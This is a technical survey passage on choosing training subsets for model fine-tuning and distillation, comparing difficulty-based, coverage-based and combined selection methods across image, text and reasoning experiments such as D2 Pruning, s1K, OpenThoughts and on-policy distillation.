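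In an example with three images, the difficulty scores are 5, 4 and 3. The first two images are similar, with a connection weight of 0.8 in both stages, and the third has no close neighbours. Selecting the two hardest images would take the similar pair. D2 Pruning instead adds each neighbour's weighted score, which gives 5 + 0.8 · 4 = 8.2, 4 + 0.8 · 5 = 8.0, and 3. It picks the first image, which lowers the second image's score to 8.0 − 0.8 · 8.2 = 1.44, and then picks the third. An easy image with many close neighbours can also get a high score, so the selection still includes some images from dense regions.

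On ImageNet, D2 Pruning did better than CCS except under the harshest pruning:

| Pruning rate | Random | CCS | D2 Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70.3% | 70.5% | 71.8% |
| 80% | 62.5% | 64.5% | 65.9% |
| 90% | 52.3% | 57.3% | 55.6% |

These leads are small, and Maharana and colleagues report the best of three settings for each ImageNet result. On CIFAR-10 at a 90% pruning rate, D2 Pruning (87.1%) and CCS (86.9%) were almost equal.

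They also fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model already trained on general text, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Training on all 2,000 reviews gave an accuracy of 91.8%. With only 200 reviews, D2 Pruning gave 90.3%, CCS 87.5% and random choice 81.3%, while the hardest-first methods gave 50% to 51%, no better than guessing. The differences were much smaller on ANLI, a test of logical inference that people wrote to fool language models. With 80% of the examples removed, accuracy was 44.5% with D2 Pruning and 42.8% with random choice. With 90% removed, both gave 40.3%. Other researchers later tested D2 Pruning on larger language models.

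D2 Pruning depends on its embeddings and its difficulty scores. In one ImageNet example, it left out pictures of dolphins because their embeddings were close to that of a water landscape. When Maharana and colleagues gave every CIFAR-10 image the same difficulty score, the selection looked much like a random one. Useful scores usually require training a network on the full data first, which reduces the computation saved by pruning. *SubZeroCore* (2025) avoids that step by selecting for coverage and density alone.

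### When hard-only selection wins

Sorscher and colleagues' perceptron teacher labels every example correctly. In *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025) let the teacher's boundary differ from the true one. They prove that with plentiful data, a perfect teacher and a perfect ranking, the hardest examples are the best choice for any fixed fraction kept. If the teacher is flawed but the ranking is still perfect, the easiest examples are best. This is because the teacher's mistakes cluster near the true boundary, where up to half its labels are wrong, and keeping only the hardest examples selects from that region.

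In the ImageNet experiment, one network both labelled and ranked the images. Keeping easy examples worked better when this network had been trained on 160,000 images, and keeping hard ones worked better when it had been trained on 1.2 million. A better network improves both the labels and the ranking, so the experiment does not show which improvement caused the switch.

*Hard Way, The Only Way* (Dohmatob, 2026) calculates how many examples to keep. When data is plentiful and the teacher and ranking are perfect, the best selection is about 2N examples, where N is the number of input numbers per example, in a thin band very close to the boundary but not right on it. For 4,000 examples with 40 input numbers each, the formulas give an error of about 2.4% after training on all of them, 0.23% after training on the best 80, and 0.27% after training on the 80 closest to the boundary. When there are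 far fewer examples than input numbers, it is best to keep the easiest 54% if the ranking is perfect, and everything if the ranking is poor.

The size of this gain depends on how the student trains. Dohmatob's student minimises squared error, which suits classification poorly. When it trains on the full data, its error falls only in proportion to the square root of N/P. The perceptrons that Sorscher and colleagues studied achieve an error proportional to N/P without pruning. Pruning lets Dohmatob's student reach that faster rate despite its unsuitable loss. Language models train on logarithmic losses such as KL, so they might gain less from pruning.

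Dohmatob also finds that the result differs for regression, where the student predicts a number instead of a class. Using all the data is best when data is plentiful and the teacher points in the right direction. Learning a teacher's token probabilities resembles regression, since the targets are also numbers.

### Which assumptions hold in distillation

The assumption of a reliable teacher is reasonable for problems that the teacher nearly always solves. However, the teacher often gets the hardest prompts in a pool wrong too, and the theory favours easy examples when the teacher is flawed. Dohmatob and colleagues apply their theory to language models that learn mathematics from small sets of hard problems, but they treat the model being trained as the source of the labels. In distillation the labels come from the teacher, so the relevant accuracy is the teacher's.

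It is harder to judge whether data are plentiful. For a student with 8 billion parameters, 43,000 prompts are very few relative to the number of weights, but the student has already learned a great deal before distillation begins. Sorscher and colleagues fine-tuned a network, pretrained on a large image collection, on 10% of CIFAR-10 selected by difficulty. It matched or beat the same network fine-tuned on all of CIFAR-10, whereas networks trained from scratch on the hardest 10% failed badly in Zheng and colleagues' tests. Pretraining is not always enough, since RoBERTa's accuracy fell to chance when it was trained on the 200 hardest film reviews.

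The perceptron theory also assumes that difficulty is unrelated to content. Its inputs vary independently in every direction, and with a perfect ranking, difficulty depends on only one direction. Keeping the hardest examples therefore leaves the variety in all the other directions unchanged, and no topic can disappear. But with real data, selection by difficulty made ImageNet's classes more unequal, and the disagreement filter made chart questions less diverse. The theorems leave out this loss of diversity, so a developer cannot use them to decide how much diversity to give up for harder prompts.

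## Language models fine-tuned on difficult or on representative examples

Pandia and colleagues measured how much variety a language model's training set loses when a developer selects examples by difficulty, which the perceptron theory cannot show. They then compared that loss with the models' accuracy. They used SFT to train Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on subsets of three multiple-choice data sets: Social IQa (social situations), CommonsenseQA (general common sense) and CosmosQA (short everyday narratives). They chose data sets on which full fine-tuning raised both models' accuracy by at least 10 points. Llama's accuracy on CosmosQA, for example, rose from 60.6% to 85.3%. The subsets contained 1%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the training examples.

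### Five difficulty scores against random choice

Each of the five scores rates an example by how the model being trained handles its correct answer:

- Perplexity is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability.
- Confidence is the average probability of the correct answer over the epochs (passes through the data) of a full training run. Low confidence counts as difficult.
- Variability is the standard deviation of that probability across epochs. High variability counts as difficult.
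- Variance of gradients (VoG) is how much the gradients of the answer's logits with respect to the input change between epochs. A high value counts as difficult.
- Pointwise V-usable information (PVI) is how much the question raises the answer's probability. It compares a model fine-tuned on questions and answers with one fine-tuned on the answers alone, and a low value counts as difficult.

These scores can contradict each other. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in three successive epochs, its confidence is 0.5 and its variability is 0.24. If the probability stays at 0.1, confidence is 0.1 and variability is zero. The second example is harder by confidence but easier by variability. Du, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Roles of Representation and Selection in Data Pruning*, selected 30% of several data sets with each of two methods meant to pick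 difficult examples. The two selections overlapped about as much as two random ones would.

No score did best on all three data sets. Variability was among the best methods on Social IQa, and VoG was the best difficulty score on the other two, with both models. Random choice was competitive everywhere and often the best method. Pandia and colleagues wrote in an earlier version of the paper that difficulty scores always do worse than random choice, but the later results do not support this. Most methods stopped improving by the time they used half the data, so the choice of examples mattered mainly for small subsets.

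Every training run used three epochs and the same batch size, so models trained on smaller subsets also received fewer updates. Difficult examples might need more than three epochs. However, Du and colleagues trained much smaller language models for 15 epochs, and difficult examples were still competitive only when the subset held more than 30% of the data.

The scores also take a lot of computation. Confidence, variability and VoG require training on the full data first, which Pandia and colleagues estimate takes nine times as much computation as perplexity, while PVI takes eighteen times as much. A developer who has already trained on the full data gains little from selecting a subset, unless the scores can be reused for other models.

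### How well a subset covers the pool

To find out why random selection did so well, Pandia and colleagues applied their coverage measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the full data's distribution across clusters and the subset's. They embedded each example using the last layer's activations at the last token, taken from the model before fine-tuning. They averaged the divergence over ten random seeds and over cluster counts that doubled from 2 to about the size of the subset.

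Suppose the full data fall into three clusters with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the hardest examples fall into the same clusters with shares of 10%, 20% and 70%. The averages of the two sets of shares, M, are 30%, 25% and 45%. The two KL divergences are then

- from P to M: 0.5 · log (0.5/0.3) + 0.3 · log (0.3/0.25) + 0.2 · log (0.2/0.45) ≈ 0.148
- from Q to M: 0.1 · log (0.1/0.3) + 0.2 · log (0.2/0.25) + 0.7 · log (0.7/0.45) ≈ 0.155

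Their average, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is about 0.15. A random subset of 20 examples might have shares of 55%, 25% and 20%, which gives a divergence of only 0.002.

Random choice had the lowest divergence on every data set, with both models and at every budget. Across all methods and budgets, subsets with a lower divergence tended to produce more accurate models. These are the rank correlations between divergence and accuracy, where −1 would mean that the two rankings are exactly opposite:

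| | Llama 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | −0.71 | −0.83 |
| CosmosQA | −0.87 | −0.88 |
| Social IQa | −0.81 | −0.90 |

These correlations probably overstate the importance of coverage, because they pool subsets of different sizes. A larger subset usually gives higher accuracy, and it also has to resemble the full data more closely. A subset with 75% of the examples cannot have a divergence above about 0.10, while a subset with 1% can reach about 0.67. Size alone would therefore produce a negative correlation between divergence and accuracy. Computing the correlation separately for each subset size would remove this effect.

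The test questions also came from the same data sets as the training examples, so a subset that resembles the full data will resemble the test, which favours coverage. That resemblance is not guaranteed when a developer wants the student to do well out-of-domain.

### One example from each cluster

Pandia and colleagues then built a selection method from the same components. To select 2,500 examples, the method sorts the data into 2,500 clusters and draws one example at random from each. This requires one pass of the model over the data and no training.

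The method gives every cluster the same weight whatever its size, so it does not quite minimise the divergence. In the example with three clusters, equal shares would give a divergence of 0.017, which is higher than the random subset's. With thousands of clusters the difference should be smaller, because k-means places more clusters where examples are dense. The method therefore falls between copying the pool's proportions and balanced sampling.

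On the three multiple-choice data sets, it did about as well as random choice and only occasionally better. Its accuracy rose more steadily with the size of the subset, and with 25% of the data it came close to full fine-tuning. Pandia and colleagues argue that a tie should be expected because a random sample of a fairly uniform data set already covers it well. Du and colleagues offer a less favourable explanation. They argue that a model's activations do not show how close an example is to the boundary between right and wrong answers. In their tests, methods based on activations did no better than random choice, while methods based on gradients generally did better.

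### A mixture of many domains

Coverage should matter more when the data are more varied. Pandia and colleagues therefore fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B on subsets of 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, a mixture of instructions and responses from many domains. They tested the models on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), BBH (difficult problems that the model reasons through in writing) and HumanEval (short Python programming problems, counted as solved if any of ten attempts works).

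The table gives accuracy as a percentage. The rows for difficulty show whichever of four scores did best in that column (the comparison left out PVI). This makes difficulty look more effective than it would be in practice, since a developer would have to choose a score in advance.

| | 1% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (all data: 62.2) | | | | | |
| One per cluster | 61.6 | 62.6 | 62.7 | 62.1 | 62.6 |
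| Random | 60.9 | 61.2 | 61.6 | 61.9 | 61.7 |
| Best difficulty score | 61.7 | 61.8 | 61.8 | 61.6 | 62.1 |
| BBH (all data: 48.5) | | | | | |
| One per cluster | 48.6 | 48.8 | 49.6 | 48.9 | 48.4 |
| Random | 47.4 | 48.8 | 48.5 | 49.6 | 48.2 |
| Best difficulty score | 45.7 | 49.7 | 49.4 | 49.0 | 48.3 |
| HumanEval (all data: 45.9) | | | | | |
| One per cluster | 30.5 | 31.8 | 34.9 | 39.6 | 40.2 |
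| Random | 30.8 | 36.5 | 31.1 | 36.4 | 37.5 |
| Best difficulty score | 30.5 | 33.6 | 33.1 | 32.6 | 32.3 |

Selecting one example per cluster gave the best result in 10 of the 15 columns. It lost to a difficulty score on MMLU at 1% and on BBH at 5%, and to random choice on BBH at 15% and on HumanEval at 1% and 5%. Its average lead over random choice was less than one point on each benchmark. The HumanEval scores are noisy: random choice scored 36.5% with 5% of the data but 31.1% with 10%, a drop larger than any lead in the table. The choice of examples hardly mattered on MMLU, where every method scored between 59.6% and 62.7% at every budget.

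The clearest result is that some difficulty scores failed in the smallest subsets. With 1% of the data (500 examples, or about 12 updates), the model scored 47.4% on BBH when the examples were chosen at random, 11.5% when they were chosen by perplexity, and 7.5% when they were chosen by variability. On HumanEval, it scored 30.8% with random choice and 6.5% with perplexity. The same models scored normally on MMLU, where the answer is a single letter, so they had probably kept their knowledge but stopped writing longer answers in a usable form. With 5% of the data, variability gave the best BBH score of any method, so the damage was confined to very small subsets. Image classifiers failed in a similar way when researchers trained them on only the hardest tenth of the images.

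### Two attempts to combine difficulty and coverage

If difficult examples fail because they cover too little, a method that first ensures coverage and then favours difficult examples might do better than either aim alone. Pandia and colleagues tried this in two ways.

D2 Pruning picks examples with high scores and then lowers the scores of their neighbours. In these tests, the difficulty score was variability and the embeddings were the model's own activations. On CommonsenseQA and CosmosQA, D2 Pruning did consistently worse at small budgets with both models. It usually scored below VoG alone, and in some cases well below the model's accuracy before fine-tuning. On Social IQa, however, it was sometimes the best method.

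Social IQa is also the data set on which variability did well by itself, so the result may be due more to variability than to D2 Pruning. Maharana and colleagues also used variability in their tests on text, where D2 Pruning mostly beat random choice, but they were training classifiers. *Data Pruning by Information Maximization* (2025) tested D2 Pruning on Llama 2 7B with a different score, which measures how well an example's gradient matches those of the target tasks. With 1% or 5% of a pool of about 270,000 instructions, D2 Pruning came second on MMLU among the selection methods compared, about two points behind the paper's own method. On BBH at 5%, it trailed that method by 5.5 points. D2 Pruning can thus work on language models when its score measures relevance to the target tasks, though the score requires examples of those tasks.

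In the other, simpler attempt, Pandia and colleagues kept the clusters but took the highest-perplexity example from each instead of a random one. This brought no noticeable gain and lowered accuracy at small budgets, for example with Llama on CommonsenseQA and OLMo on Social IQa.

This comparison separates the two aims better than the correlations do, because both versions draw one example from every cluster and differ only in difficulty. It also suggests why the harm appeared at small budgets. With 1% of the data, the method takes the hardest of 100 examples in each cluster on average, compared with the harder of two at 50%. The hardest example in a hundred may well have a wrong or badly written answer. With images, sampling evenly across difficulty worked only after researchers had discarded the very hardest examples, and doing something similar might have helped here.

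### Experiments that favour difficult examples

Difficulty has done better in other comparisons. Cui, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *H-MSAE*, selected 50,000 examples from the full Tülu 3 mixture of 939,000 and fine-tuned Qwen3 models of three sizes. One of their difficulty scores, IFD, compares how well a model predicts the response with and without the instruction. Their own method splits each example's embedding into many learned concepts. It favors examples whose concepts the subset doesn't yet cover well and whose quality a separate model rates highly. MIG, an older method, also combines coverage with quality but relies on topic tags written by a language model. The table shows average scores over nine benchmarks, with the six that have checkable answers weighted equally with the three that rate open-ended answers.

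| | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 43.3 | 55.5 | 57.3 |
| Difficult by IFD | 44.3 | 56.6 | 60.2 |
| MIG | 45.3 | 57.4 | 60.6 |
| H-MSAE | 46.3 | 58.2 | 61.6 |

Selecting examples by IFD beat selecting them at random at every model size. For the two smaller models, most of the lead came from the open-ended benchmarks. On benchmarks with checkable answers, they led by only 0.03 and 0.4 points, which fits Pandia and colleagues' close results on similar tests. The larger lead at 8 billion parameters may partly reflect one bad run, since the 8-billion model trained on random examples scored 66.7% on MMLU, below the 71.7% scored by the 4-billion model trained the same way.

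Cui and colleagues also provide evidence that quality matters as well as coverage. They measured diversity by effective rank, which is closely related to the Vendi score. MIG's subset had a lower effective rank than the random subset (149 against 156) but much higher quality ratings, and MIG did better at every model size. When Cui and colleagues removed the quality ratings from their own method, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's average score fell from 46.8 to 45.4. Adding quality to coverage therefore helped, unlike adding perplexity.

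The size of the training set may explain some of the conflict. In *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math models on between 1,000 and 128,000 mathematics problems from one range of difficulty at a time. They measured difficulty by the length of the reference solution. For each training set size, accuracy was highest at a medium difficulty, and the best difficulty rose as the set grew. In a related test, removing the 10% of examples with the longest solutions helped when data were scarce, and removing the 10% with the shortest helped when data were plentiful. Longer solutions also contain more text to learn from, so the amount of training text varied along with difficulty.

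Liu and colleagues explain the shift with an upper limit on the test loss. Leaving out small terms, the limit is

training loss + C · √( K / (2n − 1) ) + C · TV

Here n is the number of examples, C is the largest possible loss, and K measures how far fine-tuning moves the model from where it started. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the training and test distributions. They suggest that hard examples require larger changes to the model and so increase K, though the formula does not prove this. K matters less as n grows. Easy examples may be too unlike the test, which increases TV, and more data of the same kind does not reduce TV.

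The TV term applies to missing topics as well as to missing difficulty. In the earlier example with three clusters, the hardest examples were split 10%, 20% and 70% across the clusters, while the full data was split 50%, 30% and 20%. If the test resembles the full data, TV is at least 0.5 for the hardest examples and zero for random sampling. Training on more examples with the same split would not remove this part of the limit.

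By this reasoning, the 50,000 examples that Cui and colleagues selected could include harder material than the 500 to 12,500 that Pandia and colleagues took from Tülu 3. But size cannot explain all of these results. *The Harder The Better* (2025) reports that models generalised better from difficult examples than from random ones with only about 2,600 training examples from Alpaca, a collection of machine-written instructions. Conversely, Xia, Yu and colleagues retested several scoring methods on far larger pools in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* and concluded that random selection is nearly sufficient.

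### What carries over to disagreement filters

None of the scores that Pandia and colleagues tested involves a teacher. High perplexity can mean that the student lacks a skill the teacher has, but it can also mean that the question is ambiguous or that the answer in the data is wrong. A disagreement filter would treat these cases differently, because a capable teacher might answer consistently when the student lacks a skill but give scattered answers in the other cases. The weak results for difficulty therefore do not show that disagreement is a poor guide to what a student can learn.

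The concern about coverage applies more directly, since it depends only on which prompts remain. Before training, a developer can measure the divergence between the filtered prompts and the pool, which takes one pass to compute embeddings. How much a given divergence reduces accuracy is less certain. Pandia and colleagues found a correlation between the two and leave causation to future work.

The share of prompts that a filter keeps also matters. The filter on chart questions kept about 31% of its pool. On the multiple-choice data sets, the selection method made little difference once the subset was somewhat larger than that. A developer who instead kept only the top 1% of prompts by answer divergence would train on as small a fraction of the pool as in the experiments where selecting by variability or perplexity badly hurt BBH scores.

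## Choosing a thousand reasoning problems: difficulty, diversity or both

Keeping a very small part of a pool does not always harm the student. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) kept 1,000 of about 59,000 problems and trained a strong reasoning model on them. Their teacher, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, wrote out its reasoning and an answer for every problem. The student, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, learned from these texts by SFT. The team wanted problems that were both hard and varied, and also tested selecting for only one of these qualities.

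### From 59,000 problems to 1,000

The team selected the final set, called s1K, in three steps:

1. Quality: discard problems for which the request to the teacher failed, and problems with faulty text, such as a reference to a missing picture. About 52,000 remained.
2. Difficulty: let Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct try every problem, and discard those that either model solves. About 24,500 remained.
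3. Diversity: have a language model sort the problems by subject area. Pick an area at random, then draw a problem from it, favouring those with long teacher reasoning. The team filled most of the set by repeating this step.

The third step is a form of balanced sampling that uses subject areas instead of clusters. It also takes difficulty into account again, because the team assumed that harder problems need longer reasoning.

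The second step resembles a disagreement filter because the 32-billion-parameter model is the student before training. Each method discards problems that both the student and the teacher solve, and usually keeps those that only the teacher solves.

But the second step compares the student's answer with a reference answer, without checking the teacher's. It therefore discards problems that only the student solves and keeps those on which both models make the same mistake. A filter based on disagreement would keep the first group and discard the second. Problems that both models fail may be common, since Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, a thesis by a member of the s1K team, reports that around half the answers in s1K are wrong. The second step keeps only problems that the student failed, so both models failed on roughly half of the set.

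The smaller Qwen model also affects which problems are kept. Suppose the teacher always solves a problem, the student solves it 40% of the time and the smaller model 20% of the time. With one attempt each, the student and the smaller model both fail 0.6 · 0.8 = 48% of the time, so the second step discards this problem about half the time. A disagreement filter that draws 16 responses would almost always keep it.

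### Difficulty and diversity tested separately

Muennighoff and colleagues trained the same student on four other sets: 1,000 random problems, 1,000 problems drawn evenly across subject areas without regard to difficulty, the 1,000 problems with the longest reasoning, and the full pool. They tested each student on AIME 2024 (30 competition mathematics problems), MATH500 (500 mathematics problems) and GPQA Diamond (198 doctoral-level science questions). The table shows accuracy in per cent, followed by the 95% confidence interval for the difference from s1K in percentage points.

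| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 1,000 | 36.7 (−26.7 to −3.3) | 90.6 (−4.8 to 0.0) | 52.0 (−12.6 to 2.5) |
| Diversity only | 26.7 (−40.0 to −10.0) | 91.2 (−4.0 to 0.2) | 54.6 (−10.1 to 5.1) |
| Longest only | 33.3 (−36.7 to 0.0) | 90.4 (−5.0 to −0.2) | 59.6 (−5.1 to 10.1) |
| Full pool of 59,000 | 53.3 (−13.3 to 20.0) | 92.8 (−2.6 to 2.2) | 58.1 (−6.6 to 8.6) |
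| s1K | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |

The student trained on s1K did better than the students trained on the other small sets in eight of nine comparisons. The exception was on GPQA Diamond, where the student trained on the longest problems did best. The student trained on problems chosen only for diversity scored 26.7% on AIME, the same as before training.

Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so a difference of a few problems looks like a large gap in scores. The student solved 15 problems after training on s1K, 11 after the random set, 10 after the longest problems and 8 after the diverse set. How researchers run the test can matter as much as some of these differences. The team raised the s1K student's score from 15 problems to 17 by making it continue reasoning when it would have stopped.

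Only three of the nine intervals for the small sets lie entirely below zero: two on AIME (random and diversity only), one on MATH500 (longest only) and none on GPQA Diamond. The intervals understate the uncertainty because they account for the limited number of test questions but not for variation between random draws of 1,000 problems or between training runs. Across all 728 questions, the student answered 594 correctly after training on s1K, 580 after the longest problems, 572 after the diverse set and 567 after the random set. The evidence that s1K is better than a random set is fairly good. The evidence that diversity adds something to difficulty is weaker, and the results give little basis for ranking the three simpler methods.

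The comparison also doesn't fully separate the effects of difficulty and diversity. The "longest only" set was chosen by the length of the reasoning, without checking whether the Qwen models solved each problem. s1K used both criteria, so its lead over the longest problems could come from that check as well as from diversity. No student was trained on a random sample of the 24,500 problems that passed the second step, so the part of the procedure most like a disagreement filter hasn't been tested on its own.

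Training on the full pool took 394 GPU hours, compared with 7 for s1K, and gave one more correct answer across 728 questions. Yang argues that the student had already learned to reason during pretraining, and that fine-tuning only taught it to write its reasoning out. This would also explain why wrong answers did so little harm. A student that had not already learned to reason might need many more problems.

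### More sources, lower scores

The s1K experiments suggest that diversity helps when combined with difficulty. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, came to a less favourable view of diversity after more than 1,000 experiments on training sets for reasoning. In most, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by SFT on 31,600 examples, with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. They tested on eight benchmarks in mathematics, code and science.

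They first trained a student on each question source separately, including 27 sources of programming questions, and ranked the sources by the results. They then mixed equal numbers of questions from the best 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 sources. The last column below is the average score of those sources when used separately, assuming the ranking followed the overall average.

| Code sources in the mixture | Accuracy of the mixture | Average of the sources used separately |
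|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.9% | 38.8% |
| 2 | 41.3% | 38.6% |
| 4 | 38.6% | 38.0% |
| 8 | 37.0% | 36.9% |
| 16 | 36.4% | 35.3% |

Accuracy fell by almost five points between two sources and sixteen, and one or two sources also worked best in mathematics and science. Guha and colleagues conclude that the quality of the sources matters more than their diversity. But because they added sources in order of rank, every larger mixture also contained weaker questions. With four or more sources, the mixtures scored about as well as their sources did separately, so the weaker questions explain most of the decline. The two best sources did 2.7 points better together than separately. The standard errors are about half a point, but judging by the first row, two runs on the same source seem to be able to differ by a point or more. Mixing sources of equal quality would test diversity better.

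Variety across fields mattered much more than variety within a field. The student scored 58.8% on mathematics and 12.4% on code after training on the best mathematics source. It scored 47.9% on mathematics and 27.5% on code after training on one of the two best code sources. A set can draw on very few sources within a field with little effect on scores, but leaving out a whole field can lower them substantially.

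The number of different questions mattered little in another experiment. Guha and colleagues kept the number of examples fixed and had the teacher answer each question 1, 4 or 16 times. With 16 answers per question, 31,600 examples need only 1,975 questions. In science, after removing exact duplicates, 16 answers per question gave an average of 36.2%, compared with 35.0% for one answer. In mathematics, four answers worked best and 16 came second. The result doesn't show that variety as a whole is unimportant, because the teacher can solve a problem in several ways and the extra answers therefore add variety too.

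Difficulty filters helped more clearly. One filter kept the questions that GPT-4o-mini rated hardest, and it worked best for code. Another kept the questions that drew the longest answers from a language model, and it worked best for mathematics and science. The best filter beat random choice by about 6 points in code and 4 in mathematics. In the multiple-choice experiments of Pandia and colleagues, by contrast, random choice was hard to beat. One likely reason for the difference is that several of the benchmarks used here consist of competition problems, so selecting hard questions made the training set more like the tests. Longer answers may also come with longer teacher reasoning, and so with more training text.

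Unlike the s1K student, this one kept improving as the team increased the data from 316 examples to 31,600. It has less than a quarter as many parameters, so it may have had less skill for the training to bring out, but the teacher and the problems also differed.

### Problems that look alike but need different logic

Forbidding a set from containing two very similar examples is a more direct way to increase diversity than mixing sources. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this restriction on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, in *Learning Multi-Indicator Weights for Data Selection*.

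Their method scores every training example by a weighted sum of eight indicators, including quality ratings, perplexity and the number of reasoning steps. To find good weights for a given model, it tries many combinations. For each one, it puts some of the highest-scoring examples in the model's prompt and measures how well the model then solves a small set of problems, which takes much less time than training a model for every combination. The team then fine-tuned each model on the highest-scoring 30% of the data, about 2,250 problems.

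To add diversity, they excluded examples whose similarity to another selected example exceeded 0.9. Accuracy fell on all three models:

| | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 38.67% | 72.10% | 79.08% |
| All training data | 58.61% | 64.67% | 75.36% |
| Random 30% | 50.80% | 61.49% | 75.28% |
| Highest-scoring 30% | 55.42% | 65.96% | 79.00% |
| Highest-scoring 30%, with the cap | 51.25% | 64.06% | 78.62% |
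| Change due to the cap | −4.17 | −1.90 | −0.38 |

Song and colleagues suggest that the cap on similarity removed problems that look alike but need different logic. For example, these two problems have nearly the same wording: "Ana has 12 apples and gives away a third. How many are left?" and "Ana has 12 apples left after giving away a third. How many did she have?" The first answer is 8 and the second is 18. A student that sees both has to learn the difference, but the cap might remove one. A diversity measure based on gradients, like the one in *Prismatic Synthesis*, could distinguish such problems.

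This explanation is plausible, but the team did not report checking which problems the cap removed. The loss may also have a simpler explanation. If the set stays the same size, each excluded example is replaced by a lower-scoring one, just as adding sources brought in weaker questions in *OpenThoughts*. Replacing the same number of examples at random with lower-scoring ones would show how much of the loss comes from the lower scores.

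The size of the effect is also uncertain. On the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, the change for Qwen is five problems, which could easily be chance, while the change for Mistral is 55. Fine-tuning did not help Llama or Qwen in any version, so for those two models the cap made an unhelpful training set slightly worse. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems, so the experiment did not test out-of-domain performance, where diversity would be more likely to help.

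### Difficulty first, then diversity

Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) make a more detailed comparison in *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early*. They selected 1,000 problems from M23k, a pool of 23,493 medical multiple-choice questions with reasoning by DeepSeek-R1. Like s1K, M23k already excluded every question that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct could answer. It also excluded reasoning that led to a wrong answer, which s1K did not do consistently.

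Jin and colleagues add random noise to a model's weights, then measure a problem's difficulty by how poorly the model predicts the first 100 tokens of the teacher's reasoning. Those tokens usually restate the problem, and the noise exposes problems that the model can only just handle. They measure similarity by computing the loss on the first 1,000 tokens for several altered versions of the model, and group problems whose losses change in the same way. Two problems with the same wording can therefore land in different groups if the model responds differently to their reasoning. They prove that, under certain assumptions, similar losses limit how far two problems' gradients can differ along the direction of fine-tuning.

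They removed the steps of their method one at a time. In reverse order, the results show what each step added when they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and averaged its accuracy over ten medical tests:

| Selection of 1,000 problems | Accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None of the steps below | 54.09% | |
| Discard the easier group of problems in each source | 55.02% | +0.93 |
| Also take more problems from harder sources | 55.28% | +0.26 |
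| Also spread the selection over groups of similar problems | 56.52% | +1.24 |
| Also prefer the most noise-sensitive problems in each group | 57.69% | +1.17 |

Difficulty and diversity both helped, as in s1K, and diversity added slightly more than the first difficulty filter. The gains are small and the table gives no margins of error, so their exact order may be due to chance. But the average over ten tests, seven of them out-of-domain, is more reliable than a score on 30 competition problems.

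Diversity may have helped here because of the order of the steps. Jin and colleagues, like Muennighoff and colleagues, selected for diversity only among problems that had passed the difficulty filter, so they could add variety without bringing back the easiest problems. In *OpenThoughts*, by contrast, adding variety meant using weaker sources, and a similarity cap can also force a developer to accept lower-scoring examples. Jin and colleagues also tested two older methods that select for diversity without a difficulty filter of their own, and their full method beat both. One of them, S2L, groups examples by how their loss changes during training and samples equally from the groups. On the medical questions, it came second with Llama 3.1 8B but barely beat random choice with Qwen2.5 7B. Selecting for diversity alone was therefore unreliable, even though the pool no longer contained the easy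 questions.

Their method processes 91% fewer tokens than the alternatives when it selects from a mathematics pool, but that figure leaves out a large amount of compute. The method needs a model already fine-tuned for the task in order to choose the altered versions of the model, and for the medical questions the team first trained one on the entire pool. When they stopped that training much too early, the student trained on the selected problems was worse.

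## On-policy distillation on one to sixteen mathematics problems

Eight problems can be enough for on-policy distillation (OPD), in which the student writes its own training responses. Hou and colleagues applied OPD to eight mathematics problems that the student and the teacher almost never solve, and the student's accuracy rose to 53.6%. Training on about 17,000 problems gave 53.7%, and training on eight random ones gave 52.1%. This is the strongest experimental evidence for keeping only hard prompts. But a disagreement filter is not designed to select these prompts, and other teams got similar results from easier problems and even from prompts that contain no problem.

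### Eight hard problems or 17,000 mixed ones

The student was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. The teacher, JustRL-DeepSeek-1.5B, was the same model after further reinforcement learning. Hou and colleagues took 1,000 problems from DAPO-Math-17K, a collection of about 17,000 mathematics problems, and ranked them by the two models' average success rate. They classed 199 as easy, 626 as medium and 175 as hard.

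By default, a run lasted 279 updates, or one pass through the full collection. Each update used 64 prompts and eight new responses to each. In runs with only one problem, that problem filled all 64 places, so the student generated about 143,000 responses to it over the run. Using fewer problems therefore reduces the work of collecting them but not the computation needed for training.

The team first trained 24 students on one problem each. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 42.4% before training. It rose to 48.9% on average with an easy problem, 49.8% with a medium one and 50.9% with a hard one, and every hard problem beat every easy one. The team then trained on larger sets and also tested the students on LiveCodeBench (programming problems) and the science questions of GPQA:

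| Training problems | Mathematics | Programming | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 32.4% | 19.4% |
| 8 easy | 51.2% | 40.6% | 23.7% |
| 8 medium | 52.2% | 40.1% | 24.1% |
| 8 random | 52.1% | 40.3% | 24.3% |
| 8 hard | 53.6% | 42.0% | 27.2% |
| 64 hard | 53.9% | 41.7% | 27.5% |
| All 17,000 | 53.7% | 42.2% | 27.8% |
| (Teacher) | 55.9% | 42.8% | 28.0% |

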